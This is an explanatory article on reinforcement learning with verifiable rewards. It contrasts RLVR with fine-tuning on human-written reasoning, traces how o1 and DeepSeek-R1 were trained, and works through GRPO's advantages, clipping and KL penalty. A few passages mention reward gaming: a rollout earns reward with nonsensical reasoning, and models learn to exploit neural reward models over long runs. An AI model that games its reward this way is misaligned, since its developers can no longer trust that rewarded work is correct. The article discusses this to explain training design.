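# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards: how it differs from training on human-written reasoning, and why it is hard to do stably

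## What are the two ways of teaching a language model to reason?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes an attempt, the program marks it right or wrong, and training makes attempts like the right ones more likely. The older way is to collect worked solutions and train the model to reproduce them. RLVR became widely known in January 2025 through R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, some months after OpenAI introduced o1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers.

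Both methods start from a base model, which is a language model that only continues text. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next; the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers first train the model on trillions of tokens from web pages, books and code, adjusting its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a Llama 3.1 base model that was given a sentence to continue about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplied George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

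In one school math problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get? The problem comes from GSM8K, a dataset that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI published with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). A model can give a number straight away, or it can first write that four times two is 8 dozen, that 8 dozen is 96 cookies, and that 96 divided by 16 is 6. The text before the answer is a chain of thought, which Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) define in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* as a series of intermediate reasoning steps. When they put eight worked examples at the top of a large Google model's prompt, it set a new record on GSM8K without further training.

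The steps help because each one becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next token, and "96 divided by 16" is much easier to continue correctly than the original question. Cobbe and colleagues found that a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems when trained to write out its steps, but only 5.2% when trained to give the answer alone. The practical problem is how to get a model to write good steps.

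### Copying a worked solution

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), somebody supplies the steps. Training goes through the supplied solution one token at a time. At each position the model has the question and the solution so far, and the training software looks up how much probability the model gave to the token that comes next in the solution. The quantity to be made small, the loss, is

loss = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

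where x is the question, y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the solution, and π is the probability under the model. Suppose the text has reached "96/16 =". If the model gives "6" a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.3 to the loss; at 0.9 it adds only 0.1. This is the same objective as in the base model's training, applied to a much narrower kind of text. Every token counts alike, so the word "splits" in "she splits the 96 cookies" weighs as much as the 6 at the end, and no step in the procedure checks whether the solution is correct.

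The obvious problem with training on human-written solutions is getting enough of them. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on the 7,500 training problems in GSM8K, a dataset of math problems that a bright middle-school student can solve. They estimated that the model would need at least 100 times as much data, or some 750,000 human-written solutions, to solve 80% of the test problems.

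### Trying and checking

RLVR uses the same problem but keeps only the final answer, 6, from the solution. The model being trained is called the policy (Raschka, *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*). It writes a complete answer, including the reasoning, which is called a rollout, and it usually writes several for each question. A program called the verifier, or checker, extracts the final number from each rollout and returns a reward of 1 if it is 6 and 0 if it isn't.

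Suppose there are four rollouts for Beth's cookies:

- One takes the route above and arrives at 6.
- Another works out that each batch gives every person one and a half cookies, multiplies by four and gets 6.
- Another treats a dozen as ten and gets 5.
- The last adds the four and the two, because they are the numbers at hand, and gets 6.

The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 1. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the rewarded rollouts. Many algorithms, including the GRPO algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, also lower the probability of the tokens in the failed ones. The cycle then repeats. Lambert writes in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of a book on this kind of training, that it makes hundreds or even thousands of passes over the same questions, compared with one or two for ordinary instruction fine-tuning.

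Beth's problem shows both the attraction of the method and its weak point. The batch-by-batch solution earned its reward without a person having to write it. But the nonsensical rollout that added four and two earned the reward too.

Other tasks need other checkers. Lambert gives the example of a function that should return the nth Fibonacci number. The checker runs the model's code and tests whether it returns 0, 1 and 55 for n equal to 0, 1 and 10. If every test passes, the reward is 1. There are many ways to write such a function, and the checker works without a reference solution.

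The "verifiers" in the title of the GSM8K paper are neural networks that estimate whether a solution is right, but in RLVR the word means a program that applies a fixed rule.

### Writing, grading and ranking

Accounts of reasoning models often confuse three of the ways people help train language models: writing out the reasoning, grading the steps of a model's reasoning, and ranking whole answers.

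GSM8K is the standard example of a dataset of human-written reasoning. OpenAI hired freelancers to write the first thousand problems and then a data-labeling company, Surge AI, to bring the total to 8,500, each with a solution in plain language. It asked the writers to explain their work as fully as possible, in whatever style they liked. GPT-3 drafted questions that the writers could use, change or ignore. Wang Ling and colleagues had built an earlier set of 100,000 questions with answers and written rationales for *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), though Cobbe and colleagues thought its quality control was poor.

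People can also grade a model's reasoning instead of writing their own. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had a model derived from GPT-4 write solutions to problems much harder than GSM8K's, with one step per line. Labelers then marked each step positive, negative or neutral. The dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 of these labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. People wrote almost none of the reasoning in it. In an early phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, they could write a step themselves if all the model's suggestions were bad. After that they only graded, and stopped at the first mistake in each solution.

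A model can't learn to write solutions by copying a label that marks line four as wrong. Lightman and colleagues instead used the labels to train a reward model, here a neural network that estimates the probability that each step is correct. They multiplied those probabilities to score the whole solution. For each problem, they had the solution-writing model produce a large batch of candidates and kept the one with the highest score. The chosen solution was correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems. They did not train the solution-writing model with reinforcement learning.

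In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people give feedback by ranking a model's outputs. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Paul Christiano and colleagues, 2017) set out the idea, with a person comparing two short stretches of behavior and picking the better one. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games. The best-known application to language is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Forty contractors ranked the model's answers to prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B. That chance is 50% if the scores are equal and about 88% if A's score is higher by 2.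 Reinforcement learning then pushed the language model toward answers with high scores.

In RLHF, the reward is a learned estimate of what people would like. A rater who does not do the sum may well prefer a fluent but wrong answer of 8 cookies to a clumsy but correct answer of 6, and the reward model will learn that preference along with the sensible ones. InstructGPT also shows why people confuse the three jobs. Before labelers ranked any answers, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on answers that labelers had written themselves for about 13,000 prompts.

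### STaR, the halfway method

To teach their model to write one step per line, Lightman and colleagues had the base model attempt the problems, kept the solutions that reached the right answer, and fine-tuned on those. They did not hire anyone to demonstrate the format. This method is about halfway between copying human-written reasoning and RLVR.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it for all of the training in *STaR*. They started with GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, and a handful of worked examples (ten, for a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life). The model was given these examples in its prompt and wrote reasoning and an answer for every question in the training set. They discarded the responses that ended in a wrong answer, fine-tuned the original model on the rest, and used the improved model to write the next batch, repeating this until accuracy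 stopped rising.

Each round is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the model wrote the text and a check on the answer decided what stayed in. Zelikman and colleagues show that this is close to reinforcement learning in a fairly exact sense. Let the reward be 1 if the model's answer ŷ matches the reference answer y, and 0 otherwise. The direction in which to change the parameters so as to raise the average reward is then the average, over the model's own attempts, of

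1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(r, ŷ | x)

where r is the reasoning and p is the probability that the model gives to the whole attempt. The second factor is the direction that makes this particular text more likely, and it is the same direction that fine-tuning on the text would take. The first factor is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so the wrong attempts drop out of the sum. Throwing them away and copying the rest therefore approximates the reinforcement-learning update. It is an approximation because STaR takes the model's likeliest attempt instead of a random sample and makes several updates on the same batch.

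Since failed attempts are discarded, the model learns nothing from questions it never gets right. For these questions, Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the correct answer, had it write reasoning that led there, and removed the hint before training. With the hints, GPT-J reached 72.5% on the everyday questions, against 60.0% for the same model trained on answers alone and 73.0% for a GPT-3 model about 30 times its size. On GSM8K it reached only 10.7%, against 5.8% when trained on answers alone, and the hints made little difference. The method also needs a model that can already do some of the task. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not start improving even on addition. The everyday questions have five options, so a blind guess is right one time in five and some bad reasoning gets through the filter.

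*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches at DeepMind on GSM8K, using a much larger model than STaR's. One version was trained on the human solutions. The other started with five worked examples and the final answers and, as in STaR, was trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer. Their error rates on final answers were nearly the same, 22.3% for the first and 23.5% for the second. But when human raters checked solutions that had reached the right answer, they found a faulty step in 11.4% of those from the model trained on human solutions and 19.8% of those from the other. The raters disagreed enough that the plausible ranges overlap, so this difference is uncertain. Still, one would expect it, because checking only the final answer lets solutions with faulty reasoning into the training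 data.

### The name, and the work that people still do

The term RLVR comes from Tülu 3, a family of language models released openly in November 2024. Lambert, who worked on the project, recalls that the team first planned to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards". That name fits problems like Beth's cookies, which have one true answer to compare with, but it fits code less well, because a test can confirm a program without a correct program to compare it to. The team therefore chose "verifiable" instead.

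The idea is much older. *Neural Symbolic Machines* (Liang, Berant and colleagues, 2016) used a reinforcement-learning algorithm called REINFORCE to train a network to turn questions into small programs that query a database, with only question-answer pairs as training data. *CodeRL* (2022) used unit tests to compute the reward for writing programs. Lambert calls updating a model based on whether its answer is correct "almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning", and says Tülu 3 was new mostly because it did this without damaging the model's other abilities.

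RLVR doesn't do away with human work either. Someone still has to write the problem about Beth's cookies and establish that the answer is 6. Getting the answers right is hard. OpenAI had workers solve every GSM8K problem afresh and repaired or discarded those where the answers disagreed, but a further check on a sample still found disagreement on 1.7%. If a reference answer is wrong, RLVR rewards wrong solutions. For code, someone has to write the tests. Epoch AI, a research group that interviewed people about how such tasks are made, reports that the hard parts are coordinating a growing number of task builders and keeping up the quality checks on their work.

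RLVR removes the need for people to write out the reasoning for the training questions, but the base model has usually already seen plenty of human reasoning. For example, before Lightman and colleagues collected any labels, they gave their GPT-4 base model extra training on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, including about 275 million tokens of math problems and solutions.

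## Was o1 trained on human-written reasoning, and R1 without it?

From the start, OpenAI described o1's training as reinforcement learning. There is very little evidence for the common claim that it paid experts to write out reasoning for o1 to copy, which comes from guesses by outsiders. DeepSeek's R1 went through two rounds of supervised fine-tuning, and people had edited the reasoning used in the first. The claim that R1 was trained without human-written reasoning is close to true of R1-Zero, a model DeepSeek released alongside it.

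### What OpenAI told the public about o1

OpenAI introduced o1 on September 12, 2024, and described its training in one short paragraph of *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). The company says a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" teaches the model to use its chain of thought productively, in a "highly data-efficient" process. Accuracy kept rising with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question. On the AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high school students, o1 got 74% of the answers right on a single attempt, while the earlier GPT-4o got 12%. OpenAI writes that o1 learned through reinforcement learning to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when one wasn't working, and the post doesn't mention human-written solutions.

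The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), a safety report updated that December, again describes large-scale reinforcement learning and adds a little about the earlier training data. The base model was trained on web pages, open datasets, paywalled material from partners and "custom datasets developed in-house". OpenAI lists "reasoning data and scientific literature" among the key public sources, so o1 was trained on human reasoning before its reinforcement learning began. OpenAI also collected examples of conflicting instructions, such as a user requesting something the developer had forbidden, and "supervised" o1 to follow the higher-ranking one. That sounds like ordinary fine-tuning on examples, though for deciding whose instructions to follow rather than for solving math problems.

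Three of the researchers behind o1 said more in a public talk on October 3, which has the same title as OpenAI's post *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024). Giambattista Parascandolo, who leads a research team at the company, described experiments from 2021 in which GPT-3 did better on simple arithmetic when asked to think first. But these chains of thought were short and fragile, and better ones to learn from were hard to find because people rarely write down their inner monologue. Parascandolo said the solution was to have the model develop its own way of reasoning through reinforcement learning. When an audience member asked whether different training data could explain the improvement, Parascandolo said no, because the same data would not have worked as well without the new algorithm.

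### The remark about humans writing chains of thought

The most direct statement on the question comes from a short video in which OpenAI researchers recall their "aha" moments while building o1. One researcher says the obvious way to train a model to reason is to have humans write out their thought process and train on that. The surprise was that a model trained with reinforcement learning to produce and hone its own chains of thought "can do even better than having humans write chains of thought for it". The transcript on VoiceTube, a site that publishes subtitled videos, doesn't name the speaker.

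These words do not appear in OpenAI's blog post, though many people attribute them to it. Rush and Ritter put a tidied version of the remark on a slide, with a link to the YouTube video, in *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, a late-2024 lecture on how o1 might work. Lambert watched the lecture and presented the same words as a quotation from OpenAI's blog in *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, a December 2024 post on Interconnects.

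The remark is one person's recollection in a promotional video, with no numbers, so it is weaker evidence than a technical description would be. The speaker was also comparing two methods, so OpenAI must have had some results from human-written reasoning, and its 2021 GSM8K experiments are an obvious candidate. The speaker never says that o1 saw no such reasoning. In *ChatGPT o1*, a video made within a day or so of the release, a commentator says an OpenAI video revealed that the company did not train on human-annotated reasoning at all. If the commentator meant this video, that claim goes further than the speaker did.

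### Where the paid experts came from

Lambert had given a different account of o1 in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*, a few days after the model's release. Lambert wrote that OpenAI had "likely paid high-skill annotators" more than a year earlier to create complex reasoning paths, probably several for each problem. Raters could then score these paths, and the scored paths would give reinforcement learning a starting point. Lambert also expected a reward for each reasoning step, like the one Lightman and colleagues had built at OpenAI from human labels.

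This was a sensible guess, because OpenAI had paid people to write the GSM8K solutions and to grade the steps in PRM800K, and fine-tuning can change a model's behavior with only a few thousand examples. But Lambert had no inside information about annotators and didn't claim to have any.

By December, Lambert was arguing for a simpler explanation. In that later post, Lambert considered what o1 would look like if OpenAI had used only large-scale reinforcement learning, with no reward for intermediate steps. Lambert's answer was that most of the training signal came from problems with checkable results, such as math questions, bugs with unit tests, and instructions with constraints that a program can confirm. This version no longer included paid annotators, and Lambert now supposed that where the model kept failing, other language models found the faulty step and wrote a better continuation.

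While working on Tülu 3, Lambert's team left RLVR running for much longer than was useful, and the model began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one answer. OpenAI's published samples of o1's reasoning are full of similar phrases. If rewarding correct answers can produce them, there is less reason to think that people wrote them for o1 to copy, though this doesn't show how OpenAI trained it.

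The version with human experts reappeared after R1 came out, in *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (January 29, 2025) by ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles. The analysis repeats the foundation's earlier account of o1 and its successor o3, in which OpenAI generates chains of thought, has human experts and automated systems label the steps, and trains the base model on the result. ARC Prize calls this speculation and says it had no other choice because the models are closed. But a later table of scores lists "SFT" for o1 and "No SFT" for R1-Zero without marking the o1 entry as a guess, so someone who read only the table would come away with the common story.

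ARC Prize's wording adds to the confusion because it uses "SFT" to mean labeling by human experts. The text for fine-tuning can also come from a model, as it did in STaR. The same table labels R1 "SFT", although the reasoning in its fine-tuning data originally came from a model.

### What is still unknown about o1

OpenAI did not say in its 2024 accounts where o1's reward came from. Programs that check answers are the most likely source, given how much o1 improved at math and code, but a neural network could have supplied some or all of it. In its September post, OpenAI describes using a "learned scoring function" to pick the best of 1,000 finished answers to each AIME question, which raised accuracy to 93%, but does not connect the function with training. At the October talk, someone asked whether o1 was good only at math because the reward model had focused on math. The speakers replied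 that o1 was good at many other things, and did not describe the reward.

The data mixture is missing too. The closest description is of o1-mini, a smaller, cheaper version of o1. Hongyu Ren, another of the speakers, said OpenAI gave reasoning data more weight in o1-mini's pretraining, then put the model through the same reinforcement learning process as o1.

OpenAI also did not say whether it first trained o1 on human-written examples. Every public statement above would still be true if it had fine-tuned the model on a thousand expert solutions to give it a usable format, then spent months on reinforcement learning. Rush and Ritter worked from the assumption that o1 did not learn from expert examples, but they listed their sources as discussions with experts, published research and rumors on social media. They arrived at four candidate methods, including one that was essentially STaR, in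 which the model trains on its own successful attempts, and one that resembled AlphaZero, which learned chess by searching through possible moves and playing against itself.

### R1-Zero

DeepSeek published far more about its training than OpenAI did. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company applied reinforcement learning to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without fine-tuning it first. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the model had put its reasoning and answer inside the required tags. The resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on AIME during training.

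DeepSeek skipped the worked solutions partly because of their cost, and partly because it suspected that a model trained to copy them would explore less. People who write out a solution usually leave out the parts where they doubted a step or went back to check it.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. The model was also weak at tasks outside its training, such as writing. ARC Prize tested R1-Zero on its own puzzles and found little sign of incoherent reasoning there. R1-Zero scored 14%, R1 15.8%, and o1 at its lowest setting 20.5%. ARC Prize concluded that fine-tuning isn't necessary for accurate and readable reasoning in areas where answers are easy to check. That seems right for R1-Zero, though the evidence comes from only one benchmark.

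### R1, stage by stage

DeepSeek built R1 to fix these problems, starting again from the same base model. Before any reinforcement learning, it gave the model a small round of fine-tuning, called a "cold start", on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. Annotators made these examples by rewriting R1-Zero's own traces to sound more natural. It is hard to say whether this counts as human-written reasoning, because people shaped the wording of solutions that a model had found by trial and error.

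DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, much as it had for R1-Zero. It added a reward for keeping to one language, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. This made the model slightly less accurate, but DeepSeek kept the reward because people found the output easier to read.

The third stage was another round of fine-tuning, on about 800,000 samples. For the reasoning samples, DeepSeek had the model generate answers and kept the good ones, as STaR did on a much smaller scale. The other samples covered non-reasoning tasks, including writing, and drew on examples DeepSeek had already used to train its chat model, DeepSeek-V3, from the same base model.

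The last stage of training was a second round of reinforcement learning. Programs still checked the reasoning problems, while reward models scored helpfulness and safety on general requests. DeepSeek used those preference scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. DeepSeek-V3, rather than people, judged which answers were more helpful. It compared two answers to the same request, four times for each pair, and DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs where the difference was clear.

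People wrote some of R1's training data. For tasks with no reliable reward, DeepSeek says it used human annotation to create fine-tuning examples and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps.

DeepSeek tested a checkpoint from the end of each stage. In the table, AIME and CNMO are high school math competitions from the United States and China. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model. All figures are percentages.

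| Checkpoint | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | Cold-start fine-tuning | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | First reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
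| R1 | Second reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

(The R1-Zero figure for AIME comes from the revised version of DeepSeek's paper. ARC Prize, writing in January 2025, quoted 71%.)

R1-Zero and Dev1, in the first two rows, were trained separately from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which scored 15.6% on AIME at the start of R1-Zero's run. A long run of reinforcement learning raised that to 77.9% in R1-Zero, while training on a few thousand examples that people had edited raised it to 59.0% in Dev1. Dev1's score is high for such a small dataset, but the examples owed their quality to R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. DeepSeek attributes the remaining gap to the size of the cold-start set. Dev1 did better than R1-Zero on some other tests, such as the programming test LiveCodeBench, where it scored 57.5% to R1-Zero's 50.0%.

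Reinforcement learning then recovered most of the difference in math, raising AIME accuracy from 59.0% to 74.0%. By the end, R1 was 1.9 points ahead of R1-Zero on AIME, or less than a third of a question on a 15-question exam. It was more than 9 points behind on CNMO, and it scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, compared with R1-Zero's 75.8%.

For contest math and science, the fine-tuning and the training after it added almost nothing over reinforcement learning alone. The gains were in following instructions, writing answers that a judge prefers, and programming. R1's rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, was 2029, compared with 1444 for R1-Zero. R1-Zero, rather than R1, is the evidence that a model can learn to reason without copying.

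### What the base model had already read

Even R1-Zero began with a base model that DeepSeek had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek says they came from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that it did not deliberately add synthetic data. But it admits that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI models, and that the base model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly.

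It is hard to know how much this mattered, because DeepSeek doesn't estimate how many such answers there were or test a base model trained without them. They probably included little of o1's raw reasoning, because OpenAI hid it at launch, partly for competitive reasons, and showed users only a summary. Answers from older models such as GPT-4 would have been much easier to find online, and many of them contain step-by-step solutions.

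Human-written text in the pretraining data probably mattered more. DeepSeek writes that this data held a great deal of math and code, so the base model had already been trained on many examples of reasoning. It could therefore produce plausible attempts, and reinforcement learning could strengthen the good ones. ARC Prize described R1-Zero as the prototype of a way of training with "zero human bottlenecks". That is too strong, because R1-Zero's first correct answers depended on text that people had written, even though it had no human-written solutions to copy during reinforcement learning.

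### Pipelines that use both

Other developers were also combining the two methods. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi k1.5 in the same month as R1. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, the developers fine-tuned the model on long chains of thought before starting reinforcement learning. Its answers became more accurate but took a lot of computation to generate, so the team added a second round of reinforcement learning that favored shorter answers. This cut the average length of answers to AIME problems by about 20%.

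Copying can also come after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on the output of its reasoning model, a practice known as distillation, and this made them better at reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes a way to use reinforcement learning to produce good material for copying. A teacher model gets both the problem and its solution, and has to write an explanation that helps a student model learn. This is close to the hints in STaR, where the model saw the right answer and had to supply the reasoning, but here the reward depends on how much the explanation helps the student, and the teacher never has to solve the problem by itself.

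DeepSeek used both copying and reinforcement learning to train R1, while OpenAI, as far as outsiders can tell, relied mainly on reinforcement learning for o1. It therefore makes little sense to identify OpenAI with copying and DeepSeek with reinforcement learning. It is more useful to distinguish the methods themselves, which for a pipeline like R1's means checking at each stage who or what wrote the text and whether the model is copying it or being rewarded for it.

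## How does training against an automatic checker work?

R1-Zero is a good example of how training against a checker works because DeepSeek published most of its settings. DeepSeek trained the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm it had introduced in 2024 with an earlier math model.

### One training step

Each R1-Zero training step used 32 questions, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. The software placed each question in a short template that introduced a conversation between a user and an assistant. The assistant was to reason first and then answer, putting each part in its own pair of tags. The template contained no advice on how to solve the question, because DeepSeek wanted to see how the model would develop without it.

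The model then wrote 16 rollouts for each question, or 512 in all. It drew each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differed. GRPO depends on this variety because it compares attempts at the same question.

After the checker scores the rollouts, the software computes an advantage for each one, which measures how much better or worse it scored than the rest of its group. The advantages set the direction and size of the changes to the model.

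In practice, DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, shuffled them into 16 batches, and updated the model once on each batch. By the last batch, the model had changed 15 times since it generated the rollouts. GRPO includes a correction for this, called the importance ratio.

### What the checkers look at

DeepSeek's math data for reinforcement learning had 26,000 questions, from regional contests up to international olympiads. The model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where a program could find it and compare it with the reference answer. The reward was 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Comparing characters isn't enough, because the answer could be a number, an expression or an equation, and the same answer can be written in different ways, such as 1/2 and 0.5. When DeepSeek filtered solutions for R1's cold start, it used SymPy, a program for symbolic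 algebra, to compare expressions.

For code, DeepSeek used 17,000 contest problems and 8,000 bugs from GitHub projects. The contest problems have hidden tests for correctness and speed, and the bug fixes had to pass the project's unit tests.

Good tests can be hard to get. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two contest sites for R1's cold start. The sites don't publish their tests, so DeepSeek had an older model write programs that generated test inputs. DeepSeek then threw out the tests that correct human submissions failed, and from the rest picked tests that caught submissions known to be wrong.

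Multiple choice is the simplest case, since the program only has to compare a letter. DeepSeek had 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, nearly half of them in chemistry. Each had four to eight options, so blind guesses sometimes earned the reward. Another 15,000 questions were logic puzzles, including ciphers and arithmetic games, and many of these puzzles were generated by software.

DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is difficult to determine whether they are correct. This difficulty applies to proofs in ordinary language, but if the model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a proof checker can confirm that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. *RL from Verifiable Rewards*, a set of lecture notes, includes formal proofs among the tasks that suit this kind of training. Unlike an answer matcher, which checks only the final answer, a proof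 checker covers the whole argument and needs no reference solution. Someone still has to translate the theorem into the formal language correctly.

R1-Zero also had a format reward for putting its reasoning inside the required tags. DeepSeek added this to the accuracy reward with equal weight. If each is worth 1, a rollout with a wrong answer scores 1 with the tags and 0 without them, so the model can learn the format even from questions it can't solve. Once every rollout in a group has the tags, they all get the same bonus, and it no longer affects how they compare.

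DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for any of these tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit them in long training runs, and because retraining the reward models takes a lot of computation. Checking programs can also accept wrong work, as the four-plus-two solution to Beth's problem showed, so the lecture notes' claim that this reward cannot be gamed is too strong.

### From rewards to advantages

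A reward of 1 means more on a question the model usually gets wrong than on one it usually gets right. GRPO accounts for this by measuring each reward against the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

where rᵢ is the reward for rollout i and Aᵢ is its advantage. Suppose the model writes eight rollouts for a question and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The two positive advantages add up to 3.46, and so do the six negative ones with the sign reversed.

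Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gives the general rule. If a share p of the rollouts is correct, the advantage is √((1 − p)/p) for a correct rollout and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one. For groups of eight, this gives:

| Correct rollouts | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none in the group | 0 |
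| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none in the group |

On hard questions, training mostly reinforces the rare successes. On easy questions, it mostly discourages the rare failures.

When all eight answers in a group are right, or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from their rewards, even though it may have written thousands of tokens for each answer. Every reward equals the mean, so the top of the fraction is zero for every rollout. The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers usually add a small constant to the bottom to avoid dividing zero by zero.

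This happens often with hard questions. If the model solves a question 1% of the time, all the rollouts will be wrong in 85% of groups of 16. If it solves the question 10% of the time, they will all be wrong in 19% of groups of 16 and 66% of groups of four. Larger groups are therefore more likely to include a correct answer to a hard question, but they take more compute to generate.

Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. The lecture notes say that the theory of reinforcement learning doesn't support doing so and that some experiments suggest it is unnecessary. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, by Ge, Yin and colleagues, argues that the division works like a separate step size for each question. They prove that training converges faster with it under one simplifying assumption, and their tests on GSM8K support this result.

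Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If a correct solution contains a bad step that a later step cancels out, training reinforces the bad step too. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* calls this a fundamental failure to assign credit. The method can still work because a bad step that usually leads to wrong answers will appear in more failures than successes, so over many rollouts training tends to make it less likely.

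### The GRPO objective

The advantages go into a formula that the training software tries to make as large as possible. For one question, it is the average over the group of

min( ρᵢAᵢ , clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ ) − β · Dᵢ

ρᵢ is the importance ratio: the probability of the rollout under the current policy, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. DeepSeek writes the ratio for whole answers, while the lecture notes write it for single tokens and average over the answer. The token version is easier to follow. If a token had a probability of 0.10 when the model wrote it and has 0.12 now, its ratio is 1.2.

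The ratio ρ corrects for the rollouts coming from a slightly older policy. Multiplying by ρ gives more weight to text that the current policy is more likely to write than the older one was. In the first update after the model writes a batch, every ratio is exactly 1. That update resembles the one in STaR, where the model copied its own successful attempts, except that it also uses the failures, with negative weights.

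The clip function keeps the ratio inside a range, which runs from 0.8 to 1.2 if ε is 0.2. For a token with a positive advantage and an original probability of 0.10, the formula increases as the probability rises to 0.12, then stops increasing. If the advantage is negative, the formula increases as the probability falls to 0.08, then stops. The min makes the limit one-sided, so if a token from a good rollout has become less likely by accident, the formula still pushes its probability back up, however far it has fallen.

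Clipping is meant to keep one batch from changing the model too much, but it is not a hard limit. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that momentum, which carries part of earlier updates into the next one, can push the model past the clipping range.

In R1's first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set ε to 10. As the formula is written, this lets a token's probability rise to 11 times its old value before the limit takes effect. The lower limit would be −9, but a ratio of two probabilities can't be negative, so nothing limits how far the probability can fall. DeepSeek says that a low ε removes many tokens from the update and makes the model worse, while a high ε can make training unstable.

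The last term, β · Dᵢ, is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually a saved copy of the policy from earlier in training. Dᵢ estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

Dᵢ = π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

Here π is the probability of the text under the current policy and π_ref is its probability under the reference model. If the two are equal, the penalty D is 1 − 0 − 1 = 0. If the current policy gives the text half the probability the reference model does, D is 2 − 0.69 − 1 = 0.31. If it gives the text twice the probability, D is 0.19.

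The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and for R1-Zero it was only 0.001. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore limited how far the model moved over short stretches but let it move a long way from the base model over the whole run.

### PPO and its second network

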